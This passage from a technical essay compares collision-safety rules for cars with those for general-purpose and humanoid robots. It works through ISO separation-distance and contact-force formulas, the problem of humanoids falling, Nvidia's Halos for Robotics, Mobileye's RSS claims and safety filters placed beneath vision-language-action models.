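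Simulated drivers who do react may respond faster than real drivers would. Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 m/s, 14 metres apart, and the front one brakes needlessly at 8 m/s² until it stops. If the driver behind brakes equally hard at once, the gap stays at 14 metres. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, the rear car hits the front one at about 38 km/h. If the front car had slowed by only 2 m/s over one second, the gap would have been 12 metres when the driver behind responded.

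In SafetyNet's simulations, the other vehicles adjusted their speed to avoid collisions, which probably hid some crashes of this kind. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes HUGSIM, a newer simulator that reconstructs scenes from real images and lets surrounding vehicles react to the ego vehicle. To measure the harm from needless braking, HUGSIM would also need simulated drivers with realistic reaction delays and following distances, including inattentive ones.

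## What carries over from cars to general-purpose robots

Developers of general-purpose robots face the same basic problem as designers of guards on driving models, although a robot has far more to control than pedals and a steering wheel and works within arm's reach of people. Factories already use a rule that closely resembles a car's safe following distance.

### A separation distance for factory robots

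In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing such robots. One technique the new edition covers is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows down or stops before anyone comes within a protective separation distance. ISO defines this distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace.

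*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

In the table's example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the nearest part of the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
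|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while it brakes | 0.2 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m for the last three terms together |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | |
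| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.3 m |

A car's safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) similarly includes travel during the response time, a stopping distance and, in practice, a margin for measurement errors. But RSS also subtracts the distance that the car ahead needs to brake, and it prescribes a proper response for every road user. The robot rule doesn't require the person to respond, so the robot must have stopped by the time someone reaches it, even if they walk straight at it while looking at a phone.

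Assuming that the person will not stop barely restricts a robot arm. The arm in the example stops within half a second, about as long as a person takes to react, so requiring the person to stop as well would not shorten the distance. A car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk 6.4 metres in that time. If the car had to allow for that movement, it would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

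The walking speed is an assumption, like the lead car's hardest braking. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also applies the standard's 1.6 m/s to newer sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. A person running at 4 m/s would cover 2 metres before the robot stopped, so the robot would need a distance of 2.5 metres instead of 1.3.

The distance also depends strongly on the robot's speed. The next table keeps the other values the same and assumes that the robot always brakes at 2.5 m/s², the rate implied by the example.

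| Robot's speed | Time to react and stop | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.78 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.64 m |

A robot can keep working as someone approaches if it slows down gradually. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, companies typically set one constant speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace, which slows production. The paper proposes using deep learning to locate people so that the robot can speed up when everyone is far enough away. Koopman's small operating conditions for cars make the same trade-off, allowing shorter distances if the car recognises the conditions correctly. If the network overlooks a person nearby, the robot will speed up when it should stay slow.

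### When contact is the task

With these values, the distance in the table approaches 0.36 metres as the robot slows down, which is the sum of the margins and the distance the person moves during the robot's reaction time. A robot that obeyed the rule literally could never hand anyone a cup. Cars do not have this problem because road users normally have no reason to touch each other.

Industrial robotics has another technique for these cases, called power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch a person if the contact stays below certain limits. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil from the robot, as when a robot arm bumps into someone's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something, such as a hand against a table.

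Transient contact is mainly a question of speed and mass. A simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. Let *m* be the combined effective mass, which is $m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)$ for a robot part of mass $m_r$ and a body part of mass $m_h$. If all the energy of the relative motion goes into compressing the spring, the peak force at speed *v* is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to 0.63 m/s, assuming a torso of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons (all illustrative values). If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram load, its speed limit falls to 0.49 m/s. The rule therefore has to account for what the robot is carrying, much as a car's stopping distance depends on the road surface.

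Clamping is different because the motors can keep pushing after the arm has stopped against the hand. A low speed helps little unless the robot also limits its motor force and releases the hand. Shape matters too, since a force that is harmless from a padded surface can drive a knife into the skin. A force limit alone would not account for this difference, and the 2025 standard has a separate clause on the shape and surfaces of tools attached to a robot arm.

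Someone also has to decide how much force is acceptable. The bibliography of ISO/TS 15066 lists a study of pain sensitivity at the University of Mainz, and ISO said in 2016 that it expected the contact limits to change in later editions. In the 2025 edition, the annex on separation distance is normative, so its contents are requirements, but the annex with the contact limits is only informative. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the companion standard for the robots themselves now specifies a test for the maximum force of each arm in one class of robot. Like the assumptions in IEEE 2846, these limits combine measurement with a judgement about what people should have to tolerate.

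### Homes and open-ended tasks

RSS uses lanes and priorities to determine who must respond, and a kitchen has neither. The car-park version of RSS replaces lanes with the arcs a car would follow while braking, which might work for a robot on wheels. But a robot arm can swing in almost any direction, so the distinction between motion along a path and motion across it means little for an arm.

The geometry of Nvidia's Safety Force Field carries over more easily because its claimed sets do not need lanes. A developer could define an arm's claimed set as the space the arm might sweep through while it brakes. But the proof that nobody collides holds only if everyone carries out a safety procedure in time, which a toddler or a dog may not do. The robot therefore has to prevent collisions by itself, as the separation rule already requires in factories.

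That duty is much harder to meet in a small room. In a kitchen with 1.2 metres between the counters, the robot in the example could never reach 1 m/s while someone stood in front of it in the same aisle. With the person half a metre away, it could move at only 0.18 m/s. A household robot that followed the factory rule would spend much of its time moving very slowly or standing still, and its owner might well be tempted to switch the rule off.

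ISO does not claim that the rule suits homes. According to its page for ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard excludes household products and robots to which the public has access. The people near the robot must be working adults, so the standard need not allow for children. It also leaves out the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, including those in homes. Its new edition, which had reached the approval phase by June 2026, considers the conditions for physical contact. ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, and notes that service robots can be used with people of any age or ability.

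A less obvious obstacle is that the industrial standard applies to an *application*, which consists of the robot, its tools, the workpieces and the program for one task. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be safe for working alongside people. The company that installs the robot assesses the application's hazards and chooses the safeguards.

General-purpose robots do not fit this arrangement. Their appeal is that the owner can ask for something new, such as cutting up a melon, but nobody has assessed the hazards of the robot using a knife with a child at the table. Developers could approve a list of tasks in advance, the equivalent of a car's operational design domain. Each task would be easier to analyse, but the robot would be less general.

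### Harm without a collision

A distance rule covers most of the harm a car can do, because cars injure people mainly by hitting them. A robot can keep its arm well away from everyone and still scald somebody by tipping a kettle. It can also drop a box on someone's foot while barely moving its arm. A 20-kilogram box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 290 joules of energy, compared with 5 joules for a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 m/s.

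Stopping, the usual response to danger, can itself cause harm. If a robot carrying a cup brakes at 2.5 m/s², the surface of the liquid tilts by about 14 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the liquid then rises about a centimetre at one edge, and more if it sloshes. A protective stop could therefore spill hot coffee on the person whose approach triggered it. A gentler stop would avoid the spill, but at 1 m/s² the robot in the example would need a second to brake and a separation distance of 2.6 metres.

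Engineers can write rules for some of these hazards. A rule could require a robot to keep full cups upright unless they are over a sink, or forbid it to release a load with a person underneath. Such rules are as precise as a following distance, but they require much more from perception. Checking a following distance takes only positions and speeds, whereas for these rules the system must detect that the cup is full, that the liquid is hot and that the object below the load is a foot.

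Industrial standards mostly avoid this problem by narrowing their scope. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. But the standard excludes loads whose nature could lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metal and acids. That is reasonable for a general factory standard, since a foundry can use specialised rules, but a household robot will encounter boiling water in ordinary use.

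### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The safety procedures for cars usually end with the car standing still, and a stationary car at least stays upright if its computer fails. A two-legged robot may fall, because it needs its sensors, computer and motors to keep working just to stay standing.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at

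$$\sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.8} \approx 7.3 \text{ m/s},$$

or 26 km/h. It also lands up to 1.8 metres from its feet. In the earlier example, the robot had to stop by the time a person came within touching distance, and a gap of 1.3 metres was enough. A humanoid that cut its power at that distance could fall on the person it was trying to protect.

The induction proofs for cars rely on a safe state, usually a standstill. A humanoid has to balance actively to stand still, and this can fail. A proof would have to cover the balancing controller, or the robot would have to reach a posture that is stable without power.

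ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that earlier standards were written for static, isolated machines.

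Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, described the project at a conference in Seoul. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work officially began in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and that they hope to publish in May 2028. The group defines the robots it covers by their risk of falling because the industry cannot agree on what counts as a humanoid. This seems sensible, since a four-legged robot with no arms can also fall on someone. But the draft excludes homes and dangerous loads, so the finished standard will not cover a humanoid making tea in someone's kitchen.

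TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics designed to work near people without a cage. When it detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. The aim is to avoid an abrupt shutdown and the restart that would follow.

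A seated robot has a shorter distance to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, sitting is a safe state. But the robot has to keep its balance while it sits down. If that takes one second after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres before the robot is seated, so the robot has to start well before the person is close. It must also make sure that nobody is kneeling behind it. As with Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, a fallback that is usually sensible can do harm if the machine is wrong about where a person is.

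Agility has published no proof that Digit always completes the crouch in time, and the press account gives no test results. A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by using a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power, but the robot could not then reach some of the places that a legged robot can.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance, compliant mechanisms and control that tolerates faults and falls. Fewer studied the standards for certifying humanoids, which Sárosi found were lagging behind the technology.

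### What Nvidia reuses from cars

On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended its Halos safety system from cars to robots. It said Halos for Robotics builds on more than 18,600 engineering years of vehicle safety work. Agility is the first company to use parts of the system, in humanoids for factories, warehouses and logistics.

Nvidia explains in a technical post which parts carry over. The table lists them beside the car versions, and the last row adds the rule Nvidia announced for cars in 2019.

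| | Cars | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | DRIVE AGX | IGX Thor |
| Base software | Halos Core, successor to DriveOS | Halos Core |
| Functional-safety standards | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 |
| Development processes and tools | Nvidia's safety processes | The same processes and tools |
| Inspection laboratory | Shared | Shared |
| Formal rule of motion | Safety Force Field | None named |

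Most of this reuse makes sense, because a memory fault can corrupt a calculation in a robot just as it can in a car. The IGX Thor chip has a separate "safety island" with its own power supply, clock and connections, and more than 22,000 mechanisms that detect hardware faults. In one configuration, the software runs AI applications and safety functions in separate virtual machines on the same computer, which helps separate the complex parts from the simple ones, as Sha requires for Simplex.

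But a fault-free computer can still carry out a harmful command. Neither Nvidia's list of the layers in Halos for Robotics nor its comparison between cars and robots includes the Safety Force Field or another formal rule of motion. Nvidia may include such a rule in an application or leave it to the robot's manufacturer. Some details are available only under a confidentiality agreement. Nvidia's claim that its proven foundation doesn't need to be rebuilt for robotics is therefore much better supported for computing than for motion.

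Nvidia says that Agility is incorporating IGX Thor and Halos OS into its own safe human-detection system for Digit. TecnoAndroid reports that Digit 5 detects people with several kinds of vision-based sensors, which Velagapudi declined to specify. He described the Nvidia computer as central to the product's computing and as part of the safety case that Agility is building. Agility appears to have designed what Digit does after detecting someone, including the crouch. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, as saying that safety has to be "validated across the entire system", which requires more than validating the computer.

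The open-source "outside-in" blueprint in Halos for Robotics uses AI agents and cameras mounted around a work site to extend a robot's perception and adjust its behaviour. A ceiling camera can detect a worker behind a shelf before the robot can, so a warehouse can remove many of its blind spots. Cars usually lack this external view, and their designers have to allow for hidden road users. External cameras could also fail independently of the robot's own sensors, though the failures would be less independent if both relied on similar neural networks. Few households would want cameras on every ceiling, so this advantage is probably limited to factories and warehouses.

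### Mobileye's claim for humanoids

Mobileye (2026) announced in January that it would buy Mentee Robotics, which develops humanoid robots, for about $900 million. It planned the first trials at customers' sites for 2026 and series production for 2028. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, was also Mentee's chairman and co-founder. He recused himself from the Mobileye board's decision.

Mobileye says in the announcement that humanoids need verifiable safety beyond "reactive collision avoidance" because they have to reason about people, shared spaces, movable objects and fragile surroundings. It lists RSS, decision-making under uncertainty and redundant systems as a foundation for defining, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in humanoids.

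The description of the problem is good, but RSS does not solve most of it. RSS has no term for a fragile object, a grip that is about to slip or a limit on contact force. Its reasoning could still be useful. Engineers could state the worst behaviour they can reasonably expect from each person nearby, define a response that keeps those people safe, and prove that the response is always available. They would need new conditions and responses for almost every kind of hazard, and for a balancing robot they would first need a safe state.

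Mobileye's more recent account, a September post on its work in cars and humanoids, is narrower and presents RSS as foundational "for automotive applications" (Mobileye, 2026). For Mentee's robot, Mobileye describes touch-sensing hands with joints that yield when pushed, an integrated design, and learning from demonstrations. It also says the robot is built to interact safely with people, but it gives no safe distance, force limit or proper response. Yielding hands can make contact gentler, which matters a great deal for manipulation, but they do not limit what the robot does with a hazardous object such as a pan of hot oil.

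The two texts may differ because one announced an acquisition and the other is a general introduction, so the difference does not prove that Mobileye has dropped the idea. The company may be working on a humanoid version of RSS, but so far it has not published one for outside engineers to check.

### Collision filters beneath robot models

Researchers have built filters for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in words and output the robot's movements. These models are the robotic counterpart of end-to-end driving models and, like them, may produce no list of objects for a filter to use.

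Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, placed a filter beneath π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, without retraining it. The filter uses perception data to calculate a function *h* over the space around the robot by solving Poisson's equation. The function is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. It provides a mathematical description of the boundary of the safe set, something Krasowski and colleagues found hard to obtain when obstacles move.

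The filter then acts as a correction. In its simplest form, it takes the velocity $u_m$ that the model proposes and finds the nearest velocity *u* that satisfies

$$\nabla h \cdot u \ge -\alpha h,$$

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to an obstacle, the more slowly *h* may fall. If *h* were simply the distance and *α* were 2 per second, the arm could approach an obstacle at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but at only 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres. Movement parallel to the surface would remain free. Wilkinson and colleagues apply the constraint to the whole arm and treat anything in its grip as an extension of the last link. They combine a fine map of the critical task area with a coarser one, so that the calculation can keep up with the robot.

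The filter raised the model's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles in the way. That was the highest rate among the methods compared, and the filtered robot also completed more tasks than the unfiltered one. The system also ran on a Franka arm in cluttered scenes with moving obstacles and people interfering.

This is a better trade-off than most guards on driving models have achieved. One likely reason is that hitting things often ruins a robot arm's task, so avoiding collisions also helps it finish. A stopped arm also causes less trouble than a car stopped in a traffic lane.

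With a collision avoidance rate of 91.2%, the robot still collided in about one test in 11. SafeLIBERO deliberately puts obstacles in the way, so these results do not give a collision rate for ordinary work, but the avoidance rate is far below the reliability that factories expect of a protective stop. The mathematical condition also applies only to obstacles in the map, so if perception misses a glass, *h* has no boundary there.

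*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for perception by reading one attention layer inside the vision-language-action model. (Attention determines which parts of the input most influence the network's calculation.) The filter needs no retraining when developers change the model, but if the network doesn't attend to an obstacle, both the plan and the filter could miss it. The tests with moving obstacles are also fairly easy. Each obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, at a speed chosen so that a competent filter should succeed, and then stops.

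In its tests, *Your Model Already Knows* counts contact with any object other than the target as a collision. The robot has to touch the target to pick it up, so that contact is exempt, and a filter based on this definition would not stop the robot from crushing the target. The software also has to apply the exemption to the right object. If a person reaches for the same mug as the robot and the software mistakes the hand for part of the mug, the filter may permit contact with the hand.

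A filter that treats a held object as part of the arm can keep a carried knife from hitting an obstacle, but it gives the knife the same clearance from a face as a sponge unless somebody adds a larger margin for knives. It also would not stop a robot from pouring boiling water next to a cup, putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove or letting go of a box at head height, because the arm can do each of these without coming too close to anything. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cites a newer benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, that covers both this kind of "semantic" safety and physical safety.

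One way to cover more hazards is to state the constraints in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters trained for a single constraint with one general filter that takes any of the constraints as a sentence. Some constraints concern collisions, while others require the robot to do things in the correct order, which a rule about distance cannot express. On the tasks with collision constraints, both kinds of filter led to fewer collisions than using no filter.

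The filters worked more reliably when the simulator gave them the exact positions of obstacles. When they used camera images and language instead, collision rates stayed high in two tasks, grabbing an object and wiping. Each task had only 50 test scenes. The filters are trained networks that have learned to predict danger from inputs that include sentences such as "do not spill". An engineer can check the inequality for *h* line by line, but can only test whether the network responds correctly to such a sentence.
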